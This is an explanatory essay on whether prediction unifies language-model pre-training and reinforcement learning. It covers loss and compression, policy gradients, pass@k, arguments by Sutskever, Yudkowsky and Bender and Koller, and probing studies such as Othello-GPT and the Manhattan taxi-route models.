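# Is prediction a unifying principle across language modelling and reinforcement learning?

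## What language models and reinforcement learners are trained to do

A language model is a computer program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to everything that could come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models. Developers usually train these models in two phases. The first phase adjusts the model to predict each next piece of text in an enormous body of existing writing. Then, in many cases, the model produces text of its own, and training steers it towards text that earns a high reward. This second phase uses reinforcement learning, a method that researchers developed for games, robots and control problems. Some researchers think both phases are forms of prediction. What that could mean depends on what each kind of training optimises.

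### Predicting the next token

Before a model processes text, a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The larger models in *K2-Horizon* (2026), a family of open models from Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, use a vocabulary of 250,624 tokens. At every position in a text, such a model gives each token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next, and these probabilities sum to one.

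Training compares those probabilities with the token that actually came next. The penalty at each position is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that token, so a confident hit costs almost nothing and a confident miss costs a lot. The average penalty over a text of T tokens is the loss, or cross-entropy:

$$\ell(\theta) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

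Here θ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and x<sub>&lt;t</sub> for all the tokens before position t. Take the sentence "The kettle is on the stove", count each word as one token, and suppose that a model gives the actual words these probabilities (invented, for easy arithmetic):

| Token | Probability | Penalty in bits (−log₂ p) |
|---|---|---|
| The | 1/16 | 4 |
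| kettle | 1/256 | 8 |
| is | 1/4 | 2 |
| on | 1/4 | 2 |
| the | 1/2 | 1 |
| stove | 1/2 | 1 |

The penalties add up to 18 bits, an average of 3 bits per token, or about 2.08 with natural logarithms. The perplexity is 2³, or e^2.08, which is 8, so the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Nearly half of the total comes from "kettle". If the previous page had been about making tea, a model that used that page might have given "kettle" a probability of 1/16. The total would then fall to 14 bits and the perplexity to about 5.

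Multiplying the six probabilities in the table gives 1 in 262,144, the probability of the whole sentence under the model. Lowering the loss is the same as raising that product, so statisticians class next-token prediction as maximum likelihood, which means choosing the parameters that make the given data as probable as possible. The loss cannot fall to zero on ordinary text, because the words so far rarely determine the next one. The expected loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the true frequencies of the possible next words.

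### Prediction as compression

The penalties are in bits because a model that gives a token probability p can store that token in about −log₂ p bits. A model that predicts text better can therefore store it in fewer bits.

Arithmetic coding is the standard way to do it. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) works through the four-letter message "AIXI". The coder divides the interval from 0 to 1 among the possible first letters in proportion to their probabilities. A has probability 0.45 and gets the interval from 0 to 0.45. The coder then divides that interval in the same way for the second letter, I, which gets 0.09 to 0.36, and continues to the end of the message. Any number inside the final interval identifies the whole message, and seven binary digits are enough to specify one here. A receiver with the same model repeats the divisions to recover the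 letters. Likely messages end in wide intervals, which take few digits to specify. The kettle sentence ends in an interval of width 2⁻¹⁸ and takes about 18 bits, plus a bit or two of overhead for the whole message.

Because of this equivalence, an ordinary file compressor can also be used to predict. If it stores a text in L bits, one can treat 2⁻ᴸ as the probability of that text.

In *Compression and Intelligence*, Greene (2026) tested the method on a megabyte of news articles published in 2026, a year after the language models used were released. Raw text takes 8 bits per byte. The common compressor gzip reduced this to 3.03 bits, and the newer zstd to 2.47. A language model with 600 million parameters reduced it to 0.80, and one with 14 billion to 0.60. Such models can also compress images. Delétang and colleagues found that Chinchilla 70B, trained mainly on text, shrank patches of photographs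 to 43.4% of their size, compared with 58.5% for the image format PNG.

These figures leave out the model itself, which the receiver also needs. When Greene counted the parameters of the smallest model, the compressed size of the news sample rose from 0.80 to 4,801 bits per byte, and he estimated that the model would compress better than zstd only on about 2.9 gigabytes of similar text. Sender and receiver can avoid sending the parameters by starting from the same untrained network and training it in step, on each batch of data as it arrives. The size of the message is then the sum of the losses over the whole of training, plus the size of the short program that runs the training, so a network that learns faster compresses better.

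### Learning from reward

In reinforcement learning, a system (the agent) is in some state, picks an action, and receives a reward and a new state. For a chess program, the state is the position on the board and the action is a move. The reward might be 1 for a win and 0 for everything else. The agent's policy, written π(a | s), gives the probability of each action a in each state s.

What the agent should maximise is the return, the total reward from some point on. Researchers often discount later rewards by a factor γ between 0 and 1:

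$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

The value of a state is the return the agent can expect from there if it keeps following its policy. In the chess example, without discounting, value is the program's chance of winning from the position. Capturing the opponent's queen earns no reward, but it may raise the value a great deal. Value depends on the policy as well as the position, so a winning position has little value if the policy will go on to lose from it.

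In reinforcement learning, nobody tells the agent which action was correct. It has to try actions and see what they lead to. It must include some it does not currently rate highly, or it will never find out whether they are better.

All of this carries over to a language model. The state is the prompt plus whatever the model has written so far, the action is the next token, and the policy is the very distribution over tokens that pre-training produced. The reward often comes only once, when the answer is complete. A policy gradient method then changes the parameters so as to raise the expected reward J. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm*, write it this way for a prompt x, an answer y and a reward r:

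$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\, r(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,\right]$$

In reinforcement learning, the model writes an answer, which is then scored. Training shifts the parameters in the direction that makes that answer more likely, by an amount proportional to the score. *Stop Thinking of LLMs as Next-Token Predictors* (McGoldrick, 2026) compares this loop with the pre-training loop. Both end in the same operation, which makes a particular token more likely in a particular context. The token comes from the data in pre-training, whereas in reinforcement learning it comes from a sequence that the model itself wrote and that scored well.

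Most practical versions subtract a baseline from the reward, so that below-average answers become less likely. In one experiment in *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026), the model wrote 16 answers to each prompt, and the baseline for each answer was the average reward of the other 15. If 4 of the 16 are right, a right answer has a baseline of 3/15 and a net score of +0.8, while a wrong one has a baseline of 4/15 and a net score of about −0.27. When all 16 are right, or all wrong, every net score is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt, so the experiment used only prompts on which the models sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed.

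### Verifiable rewards and pass@k

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare answers, a second model learns to imitate their preferences, and that model's scores serve as the reward. The tutorial *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026) explains that reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards replaces the learned scorer with an automatic check against a fixed criterion, such as whether the final number is right or a program passes its tests.

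Checking outcomes can give very different results from comparing texts. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), OpenAI researchers compared the two methods on programs written by a model. Programs that behaved incorrectly often scored higher than correct ones on a standard measure of similarity to a reference solution, because two correct programs can look nothing alike.

The same researchers popularised a measure that recurs throughout the debate about reinforcement learning. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then

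$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

A success rate of 1% gives a pass@16 of about 15% and a pass@256 of about 92%. To estimate pass@k for a real model, evaluators sample n answers (at least k of them) and count the c correct ones. The estimate is the chance that k answers drawn at random from the n include a correct one, which is 1 − C(n−c, k)/C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) stresses that this holds only if the n answers are independent attempts at the same problem.

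Two models with the same pass@1, averaged over many problems, can have very different pass@k. A model that always solves a tenth of the problems and never solves the rest has a pass@1 and a pass@16 of 10%. A model with a 10% chance of solving each problem on any attempt has the same pass@1, but its pass@16 is 81%. Song and colleagues call pass@1 accuracy and pass@k coverage.

### The stages of training

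The largest K2-Horizon model, with 375 billion parameters, is a fair example of current practice. Its developers first pre-trained it to predict the next token in 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics, scientific writing and text in many languages. Mid-training used the same objective on about 1.9 trillion tokens chosen more carefully, including long documents, worked reasoning and records of AI agents carrying out tasks. The developers then trained five separate copies by reinforcement learning, in areas such as search and scientific reasoning, with a verifier scoring the outcomes, and merged the copies' parameters into one model. The last stage was supervised fine-tuning, which is also next-token prediction, but on demonstrations of good answers.

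The order of the training stages varies. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) describe a model that went through supervised fine-tuning first, then training on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally reinforcement learning. They count mid-training as part of making the base model, which is the model before these three stages. Making the 32-billion-parameter base model took about 47 days, and everything afterwards took about nine. They also released versions trained by reinforcement learning directly from the base model, so other researchers can study reinforcement learning without the usual intermediate stages.

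Earlier training stages affect the results of reinforcement learning. In the 16-answer experiment, two runs differed only in whether the starting model had been through mid-training. The run that started from the mid-trained model received 4.3% more reward, and its answers were 12% shorter.

### Two claims about prediction

The understanding claim is that predicting text well enough requires understanding the reality that produced it. Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, said this in nearly the same words in a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. The unification claim is that pre-training and reinforcement learning use the same predictive machinery and differ in the structure of their data. Song and colleagues defend a precise version, in which training uses a single likelihood objective throughout and only the mix of data changes.

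"Prediction" has at least three senses in these discussions, which chess can illustrate. The first is predicting which move a grandmaster would play, which a program can learn to do from a database of grandmaster games. Next-token prediction is of this kind, because it predicts what a person would write. The second is predicting what will happen, such as how the board will look after the opponent's reply. The third is predicting how much reward will follow, which is called value and in chess means the chance of winning. These predictions can differ, since the move that most grandmasters would choose may be a losing one. McGoldrick imagines a program that has accurate winning chances for every position and always moves to the position with the best chance. He finds it strange to call that program a next-move predictor. It isn't one in the sense of predicting a grandmaster's move, but its winning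 chances are still predictions of reward.

The first two senses overlap in text. The next entry in a laboratory notebook is both something a person wrote and a record of what happened. The writer is also no longer always a person, since about 10 trillion tokens of K2-Horizon's pre-training data were synthetic.

The claim that prediction unifies the two fields can also mean several things, and evidence for one need not be evidence for another. The mathematical claim is that the two objectives are related, so that one can be derived from the other under stated conditions. A proof settles this. The engineering claim is that one network and one loss can serve for both kinds of training, and a working system is the evidence for it. A third claim is that both kinds of training may produce the same kind of internal model of the world's state and how it changes. Testing this means examining trained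 networks. The explanatory claim is the strongest. It holds that prediction explains what the trained system does, so that someone who knew only what it had learned to predict could work out how it will behave.

A derivation that turned the policy gradient into a likelihood loss would support the mathematical reading, but it would not show what either kind of training builds inside a network. Likewise, one network could learn from text and game records with a single loss and still use entirely separate mechanisms for each.

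## The argument that predicting text requires understanding

In March 2023, the day after OpenAI released GPT-4, Sutskever spoke with Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia. The transcript, *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023), contains his best-known argument that predicting text requires understanding. He asked Huang to imagine a detective novel with a complicated plot. On the last page, the detective gathers everyone together and is about to name the criminal, so the next word is a name. A reader who has only noticed which words tend to follow which has to guess among the characters, but one who has worked out the plot can predict the name.

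Combined with what he told Patel the same year, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. What people write depends on things outside the text, such as events and the writers' own thoughts and motives. Text is a projection of the world.
2. Some words, like the culprit's name, are hard to predict from surface patterns alone.
3. A network that predicts those words well must represent whatever produced them.
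4. Training improves prediction across an enormous range of text, and better prediction means a more detailed representation.
5. So a network that predicts text well enough understands the reality behind it.

Part of his confidence came from a 2017 experiment, recounted in The New Atlantis' *The Era of Predictive AI Is Almost Over* (2024). The OpenAI researcher Alec Radford trained a network to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon reviews. Although nobody had trained it to, the network became very good at telling happy reviews from angry ones, because the reviewer's mood helps to predict what comes next.

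Patel suggested to Sutskever that a model trained to imitate people could at best match them. Sutskever answered that one could ask a good enough model what a person "with great insight, wisdom, and capability" would do. He argued that the model could extrapolate to such a person, even if none existed, because it would have learned what makes people act as they do.

This step is weaker than the rest. The loss measures how well the model predicts existing text, and the imaginary sage has written none. If a web page begins "The wisest person who ever lived replied", an ordinary person wrote what follows, so an ideal predictor would predict an ordinary person's idea of wisdom. Sutskever relies on the network to generalise beyond its data, which low loss does not guarantee. He did say this would work only up to a point. In November 2025 he told Patel that current models "generalize dramatically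 worse than people".

### Predicting a writer and being one

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI development, gives a different reason for thinking that human text does not limit a model to human ability. In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), he argues that predicting a text can be harder than writing it. For example, a web page might list the product of two primes, followed by the primes: 10403, 101, 103. The writer only had to multiply the primes, but a model reading from left to right gets 10403 first and has to factor it to predict what follows.

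Ordinary text can also be harder to predict than to write. The results section of a scientific paper reports what an experiment found, and predicting those results may take more knowledge of nature than the researchers had. People make mistakes without trying, but a predictor has to work out which mistakes a particular person will make. A writer may spend days on a paragraph, while a language model gets one pass through its layers for each token.

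*Aren't AIs just predicting the next token?*, on the If Anyone Builds It site, gives the example of a recorded interview between a physics student and a professor, who thinks in silence before answering. To predict an answer the first time it appears, a model would have to predict the silent thinking, which would require reasoning about physics at least as well as the professor.

Yudkowsky concluded that it is "naked mathematical truth" that the prediction task is harder than being a human. Several commenters objected that he was comparing a task with no ceiling to the level at which people happen to perform. Perfect prediction is beyond any human, but so are perfect chess and perfect prediction of the signals from one's own retina. One reviewer wrote that Yudkowsky had retreated to a weaker claim, that human ability is not enough to solve the task. The weaker claim is true, and it is enough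 to rebut the idea that human text limits a model to human ability, because training keeps rewarding improvement past the human level.

But a model won't necessarily acquire an ability just because training rewards it. Yudkowsky himself says that GPT obviously won't factor large numbers. It will predict those tokens badly and still have a low loss on everything else. It could predict the culprit's name badly too.

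### What an ideal predictor has to track

There is an exact version of the argument, and it comes from computational mechanics, a field that studies how much structure optimal prediction requires. Treat two histories as equivalent if they give every possible future the same probability:

$$h \sim h' \iff P(\text{future} \mid h) = P(\text{future} \mid h')$$

*Taxonomy of Prediction* (2025) calls the resulting groups of histories causal states. *Computational Mechanics* (1999) proves that they are the smallest representation that allows accurate prediction. An ideal predictor can discard any differences between histories within a group, but it has to tell the groups apart.

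Suppose that outcome A follows one history 90% of the time and another history 10% of the time, and that the two histories are equally common. A predictor that cannot tell them apart must make the same forecast after both. Its best forecast is a 50% chance of A, which gives a loss of 1 bit per prediction. A predictor that can tell them apart can reduce the average loss to 0.47 bits.

Now suppose that the text comes from a source with hidden states, which change over time and determine how likely each token is. The history then matters only through what it reveals about the current state. An ideal predictor needs a belief, meaning a probability for each hidden state, and a way to update it. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, give the update after a token x as

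$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)} \mathbf{1}}$$

Here η is the old belief, written as a row of probabilities. The matrix T<sup>(x)</sup> holds, for each pair of states, the probability that the source emits x and moves from the first to the second. The denominator is the total probability of x, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities sum to one.

Suppose a source has two hidden states and emits either A or B at each step. It emits A 90% of the time in the first state and 10% of the time in the second. After each letter, it has a 10% chance of switching states. Both states are equally likely at the start, and the first letter is an A.

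- The first state had a 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 chance of being the current one and producing the A. For the second state the figure is 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. The belief that the first state produced it is therefore 0.45/0.50 = 0.9.
- The source may then have switched. The belief in the first state for the next step is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.
- The chance of another A is 0.82 × 0.9 + 0.18 × 0.1 = 0.756.

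Repeating the calculation gives:

| Letters so far | Belief in the first state for the next step | Chance that the next letter is A |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| A | 0.820 | 0.756 |
| AA | 0.881 | 0.805 |
| AB | 0.369 | 0.395 |
| BA | 0.631 | 0.605 |

AB and BA contain the same letters but lead to different predictions, so counting letters is not enough. The example also supports Yudkowsky's point on a small scale, because the source is always in one of two states, while an ideal predictor's belief can take a huge number of values, depending on the history. Shai and colleagues point out that even an observer who knows exactly how the source works still has to infer its current state.

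The theorem concerns the whole future, whereas training scores one token at a time. *Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) points out that a summary of the past can be enough to predict the next token without being enough to predict what comes later. Shai and colleagues use a source that repeats the pattern 0, 1, random bit. An observer who joins at an unknown point and sees 01 knows that the random bit is next and that a 0 will follow it. An observer who sees 10 cannot tell whether the 0 was the random bit or the start of a new cycle. Both should give 0 and 1 equal chances for the next digit, but the first is certain that the digit after that will be 0, while the second should give 0 only a 25% chance.

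A predictor that remembers only its current belief has to keep these two cases apart, or its prediction one step later will be wrong. A transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, can look back at earlier tokens and could work out the difference when needed. So the theorem does not require a transformer to hold the full belief at every moment, although Shai and colleagues found that small transformers did keep such distinctions.

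### Good predictions from a short memory

Real models are not ideal predictors, and a predictor can come very close to the ideal without tracking any belief. For the two-state source, one could simply record how often A follows each combination of recent letters:

| What the predictor uses | Average loss in bits |
|---|---|
| nothing | 1.000 |
| the last letter | 0.802 |
| the last two letters | 0.775 |
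| the last three letters | 0.768 |
| the whole history | at least 0.763 |

A table with eight rows, one for each combination of three letters, is within 0.005 bits of the best possible predictor.

*Prediction with a Short Memory* (Sharan, Kakade and colleagues, 2016) proved that, for any source with n hidden states, a predictor that uses only the last (log n)/ε tokens can get within ε of the ideal average loss, however far back the source's dependencies reach. When the predictor gives a token a very low probability, that token must carry information about the past, and it is now in the predictor's window. There are at most log n bits of such information, so these bad predictions cannot go on for long.

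This is a serious problem for inferring understanding from low loss, but for real text the table would be impossibly large. A vocabulary as large as K2-Horizon's allows about 16 quadrillion combinations of just three tokens. Sharan and colleagues also showed that for some sources, given a plausible assumption about which problems are hard, no fast algorithm can predict well from much less data than the table needs. A network that predicts ordinary text well must be exploiting some structure in it, but we can't tell from the theorem which structure that is.

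Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, study what predictors with limited computing power can learn. One of their examples is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off according to a few simple rules. A predictor with unlimited computing power could just run the rules. A limited one does better to learn what shapes emerge, such as gliders that travel across the grid, and how they behave when they meet. It can end up learning more structure than the program that generated the data contains. In other cases, a limited predictor learns almost nothing. A good pseudorandom number generator is a short program, but its output looks like noise to any fast predictor without the secret key.

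Limited computing power therefore pushes a predictor to learn concepts, though not necessarily those that describe the source most directly. Someone who learned about gliders without discovering the rules would understand something real about the Game of Life. Sutskever's phrase "the underlying reality" covers both kinds of knowledge, and we cannot tell from low loss which kind a network has.

### The culprit's name is one word

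The loss is an average over every token, and few tokens depend on who committed the murder. Suppose a novel has 100,000 tokens, an average loss of 3 bits per token and eight equally plausible suspects. Identifying the murderer would then reduce the total loss of 300,000 bits by only 3 bits, or 0.001%. Sharan and colleagues complain that average error gives too much credit for guessing words like "a" and "the", and suggest giving rarer words more weight.

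Understanding the plot should help a model predict much more than one name, including what the suspects say and where they go. Researchers can measure how much distant context helps, and two studies from 2024 reached different results. *Can Perplexity Reflect Large Language Model's Ability in Long Text Understanding?* (2024) found that LLaMA2, which can read only 4,096 tokens at once, had about the same perplexity as models built for much longer texts. Perplexity was also a poor predictor of how well models answered questions about long documents or summarised them. But in *What Kinds of Tokens Benefit from Distant Text?* (2024), doubling the available context improved the prediction of more than 40% of tokens in almost every setting. Models do use information from distant text, but the gain on most tokens may be small, and a model can miss much of the plot without its perplexity rising much.

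Two groups have tested models on detective stories. Gupta (2025), in *WHODUNIT*, took the idea from the interview with Huang and asked models to name the culprit in mystery stories that are out of copyright. GPT-4-turbo got 83.5% right. The models had probably read these stories and discussions of them in training, so Gupta changed the characters' names. Accuracy fell noticeably when he swapped all the names within a story, and fell less when he used names from Harry Potter or the names of film stars. Changing the names should make little difference to a reader who is following the plot, so some of the original score probably came from memory.

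In *Watson &amp; Holmes*, Leelawat and Griffin (2026) adapted a detective board game that reveals evidence bit by bit, and compared models with human players. Over nine months of 2025, the models rose from the bottom quarter of the human group to about the top 5%. They did relatively worse on the longer cases, although even those were only about 4,000 words long.

This is good evidence that language models can solve mysteries, but it is weaker evidence about prediction. About half of the improvement came with reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning to work through a problem before they answer. In Sutskever's example, the model must give the culprit's name as the next token. He told Patel that models were bad at multi-step reasoning when they could not "think out loud". A model might fail to predict the name on the last page and still identify the culprit after writing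 out a page of reasoning.

### What text leaves open

Even an ideal predictor can learn only the differences that show up in text. If an author never reveals which of two suspects committed the crime, and nothing in the book depends on the answer, the best prediction is to split the probability between them. *Textual Belief States for World Models* (2026) states more generally that one textual observation usually does not identify the true state, and that different summaries of the history can predict equally well. In the two-state example, a predictor that swapped the names of the two states, along with all the associated numbers, would make exactly the same forecasts. *Predictive Latents* proves more broadly that any reversible recoding of a summary sufficient for predicting the next token is also sufficient.

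The blog New Savanna objects to Sutskever more bluntly, asking how a machine with access only to a stream of tokens could discover the reality behind them. Sutskever had already partly answered this in his conversation with Huang. He said that networks trained only on text still learn that red is more similar to orange than to blue. Visual information leaks into text slowly, he said, but there is a great deal of text. He described an exchange rate between learning from words and learning from images, in which what a person could hardly learn from a billion words may become easy with trillions.

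That is a good answer about the relations between colours, but it does not show that a network given a camera for the first time could pick out red.

### The octopus

The best-known argument against the understanding claim is about that gap. According to *To Dissect an Octopus*, a response to the argument, the dispute goes back to a long Twitter exchange in 2018. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, define meaning as a relation between expressions and communicative intents, or what speakers want to get across. On their account, understanding an expression means recovering the intent behind it. Intents concern something outside language, such as a window that someone wants you to open. Bender and Koller argue that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn this relation from any amount of text.

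In their story, two English speakers live on separate desert islands and send each other messages through an undersea cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it is very good at statistics and learns to predict accurately how one islander will reply to the other. Then it cuts the cable and takes that islander's place. It handles small talk well. When the other islander sends instructions for a coconut catapult, the octopus replies "Cool idea, great job!" and she suspects nothing. Then a bear attacks her. She asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, and the octopus cannot give a useful answer. GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, replied "You're not going to get away with this!" when Bender and Koller tried the bear question on it.

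Current chatbots can answer the bear question sensibly. This is weaker evidence against Bender and Koller's argument than it seems, because they were writing about systems trained only to predict strings, whereas developers now also train chatbots on images and human judgements, and by reinforcement learning. For the same reason, a chatbot's good answer doesn't clearly support Sutskever's argument.

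A better reply is that Bender and Koller assume the octopus's predictions will fail in new situations, when it is an empirical question whether a good predictor's would. The octopus is supposed to predict the islander's answers very accurately, but not the answer about the bear. If it could predict that one, it would send whatever advice the real islander would have given. Bender and Koller reason that people keep expressing new intents, so the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many replies. But memorising isn't the only way to predict. In the two-state example, a single update rule handles sequences of any length, including new ones.

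Their second example is a model trained on all the Java code on GitHub, without seeing a program run, and then asked what a program will output. Bender and Koller admit that such code includes unit tests, which state the expected output for a given input. They answer that a learner could use the tests only if its developers had equipped it to recognise them. This seems wrong, because the expected output is text like any other. A model that can work out the output will predict that text better, so training will favour that ability even if nobody has told the model what a unit test is.

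Part of Bender and Koller's argument still holds. The octopus could not pick out a coconut from a row of objects. In the two-state example, it might track the hidden states perfectly and still not know what either of them is. For Bender and Koller, meaning consists of the connection between words and things, which the octopus lacks. Sutskever counts a detailed enough model of people and events as understanding. Someone who accepts all the mathematics can still side with either view, because the two sides use "understanding" differently.

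### The training task and the trained system

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, argues in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (2026) that people who deny that language models understand anything, often by calling them "just" next-token predictors, confuse how a system was trained with what it does. Evolution shaped humans for survival and reproduction, but a person doing a maths problem isn't thinking about either. Many neuroscientists also hold that the brain learns by predicting its next sensory input, which would make people predictors too, and nobody concludes from this that people can't think.

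Alexander cites an Anthropic study of how Claude internally predicts line breaks in fixed-width text. The model has to track how many characters the current line contains and compare that count with the width. It represents the count as a position on a curve that winds through six dimensions, and makes the comparison by rotating one such curve against another. The model therefore uses a kind of measurement to perform a task that is purely next-token prediction.

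This is a good reply to "just a predictor", but it doesn't directly support the claim that predicting text requires understanding. If the training task does not determine what goes on inside a network, we can't tell from the task alone whether the network understands. A commenter made the same complaint about Yudkowsky, objecting that he had shown that GPTs are trained on a prediction task but had written in his title that they *are* predictors. To find out what a particular network has learned, researchers have to look inside it or test it on cases where a shortcut would fail.

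One of Astral Codex Ten's readers objected that prediction leaves out a model's motives for producing one token instead of another. This objection hardly applies to a base model, which produces text by sampling from its own predictions. It applies more after reinforcement learning. The If Anyone Builds It page gives the example of a chatbot telling a dirty joke. The chatbot may well be able to predict that the joke ends in a swear word, but its training has discouraged swearing, so it steers towards a different punchline.

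## Othello, street maps and orbits as tests of what a predictor learns

It is hard to check whether a network has learned what produced ordinary text, because nobody can write down everything that went into a novel or a web page. It is much easier with a board game, a street map or a planet's orbit, because the researcher knows the exact state at every step. Several groups have trained networks from scratch on sequences from these sources, with no objective except predicting what comes next, and then searched the networks for a representation of that state.

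### Reading a board from Othello-GPT

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) used Othello in *Emergent World Representations*. In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board. Each new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs between itself and another disc of the player's own colour, and the trapped discs change colour. One move can flip discs in several directions, so a list of moves does not directly show who holds which square.

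Each game became a sequence of up to 60 tokens, one per move, giving the square where the player placed a disc. The network, Othello-GPT, was an eight-layer transformer that started with random parameters. It had no information that there was a board, that C4 is next to C5 or that discs change colour. One version learned from 20 million games of random legal moves, and another from four-fifths of a collection of about 140,000 championship games, with the rest held back for testing.

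On games it had not seen, the version trained on random games gave an illegal move as its top prediction 0.01% of the time, compared with 5.17% for the version trained on championship games and 93.29% for an untrained network. To rule out memorisation, Li and colleagues trained another version without any game that opened at C5, one of the four possible first moves. Its error rate was still only 0.02%.

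Li and colleagues then tested whether they could read the state of the board from Othello-GPT's activations, the numbers each layer produces as a transformer processes a sequence. Each layer of Othello-GPT produces 512 of them for each move. The researchers used probes, which are small separate classifiers, to guess from these numbers whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes, which can only take weighted sums of the activations, got at least 20% of the squares wrong. Probes with one extra layer got as few as 1.7% wrong, compared with about 26% for the same kind of probe on an untrained network.

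The linear probes did badly because they classified discs as black or white. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* that Othello-GPT represents each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. With those categories, a linear probe's accuracy rose from about 75% to 99.6%.

Some of that accuracy is easy to get, since anyone who knows who played where can guess much of the board without working out any flips. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compared the linear probe with a baseline board on which no disc ever changes colour. The probe closed 92% of the gap between that baseline and a perfect score, so Othello-GPT keeps track of flips. Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven kinds of language model on Othello, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and found similar board features in all of them, so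 the result doesn't depend on one network design.

### Editing the board

A probe shows that the activations contain information about the board, but not that the network uses it. The moves determine the board, so any network that retains the moves also retains the board in some form, and a powerful enough probe could work out the flips by itself. Even with the untrained network, a probe got about 74% of the squares right.

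Li and colleagues therefore edited the activations partway through the network until the probe decoded a board with one square changed, such as a black disc at E6 in place of a white one. They made the same change in each later layer and kept the input, the list of moves played, the same. The predictions switched to the moves that would be legal on the edited board. If the network did not use its internal board, the edit should have left the predictions unchanged or scrambled them.

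They did this 1,000 times and counted errors, meaning legal moves that the network missed plus illegal ones that it included. When scored against the altered board, its predictions averaged 2.68 errors without the edit and 0.12 with it. Another 1,000 edits produced boards that no legal game can reach, where the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The network can't have been recalling similar positions from training, because there weren't any. Nanda and colleagues later got the same effect by adding a single vector to the activations at each layer, which reduced the average from 2.72 errors to 0.10.

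This is strong evidence that Othello-GPT uses an internal board, but the board isn't the whole mechanism. Nanda and colleagues found that in the second half of a game, the network's legal-move predictions often become correct at an earlier layer than its full board does. Most of the few empty squares left by then are legal moves, so simpler rules may be enough. Editing the internal board still changed the predictions in these endgames, which suggests the network runs more than one method at once.

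### Beliefs in the shape of a fractal

In Othello, the moves determine the state of the board exactly. Shai and colleagues tested whether transformers also represent the beliefs that an ideal predictor needs when the state is hidden. They used a source that has three hidden states and emits three different letters. A belief about the source consists of one probability for each hidden state. These sum to one, so each belief can be drawn as a point in a triangle. The ideal predictor's beliefs after all possible sequences of letters form a fractal, a pattern with detail at ever smaller scales.

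Shai and colleagues trained a small transformer on the letters alone. They then used linear regression to find the plane in its 64-dimensional activations that best matched the ideal beliefs, and the fractal appeared there. It emerged gradually during training. It also appeared when they fitted the regression on only 20% of the sequences and plotted the other 80%. When they shuffled which belief went with which sequence, the regression put every point near the centre of the triangle, so the method does not produce fractals by itself.

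A second source emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the two differ. Many of its 36 belief states give the same forecast for the next bit. Distances between the transformer's activations matched distances between beliefs with an R² (the share of variation explained) of 0.95. For distances between next-bit forecasts, the R² was only 0.31. The transformer therefore kept information that it did not need for the next token. But like a probe, the regression shows only that the beliefs can be read from the activations, not how much the predictions depend on them.

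### Taxi routes through Manhattan

A test of whether a model makes legal moves can be very easy to pass. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) imagine a version of Connect Four with seven columns and 1,000 rows, in which players keep dropping discs until the grid is full. A program that ignores the board and picks a column at random will make a legal move more than 99% of the time.

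Their harder test used Manhattan's street network, which has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training sequence gave a taxi's origin and destination, then its moves, such as north or south-west. One set of routes followed the shortest paths, another followed paths that would be shortest under varying traffic, and a third was random. The transformers had up to 1.5 billion parameters and were trained only to predict the next token.

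The models did very well by the usual measures. Nearly every predicted turn was legal, a linear probe identified the current intersection more than 90% of the time, and 97% of the routes from the shortest-path model were the shortest possible.

Vafa and colleagues then took pairs of routes that reach the same intersection on the way to the same destination. Exactly the same continuations are legal after both, so a model with a coherent map should accept the same ones. The compression score measures how well it does this, and a perfect model gets 1. They also tested detours by sometimes replacing the model's chosen turn with a random legal one:

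| Training routes | Training tokens | Compression score | Valid trips, no detours | Valid trips, 10% of turns replaced | Valid trips, 75% of turns replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 120 million | 0.10 | 99% | 8% | 0% |
| Shortest paths, varied traffic | 1.7 billion | 0.05 | 96% | 3% | 0% |
| Random walks | 4.7 billion | 0.50 | 99% | 100% | 74% |

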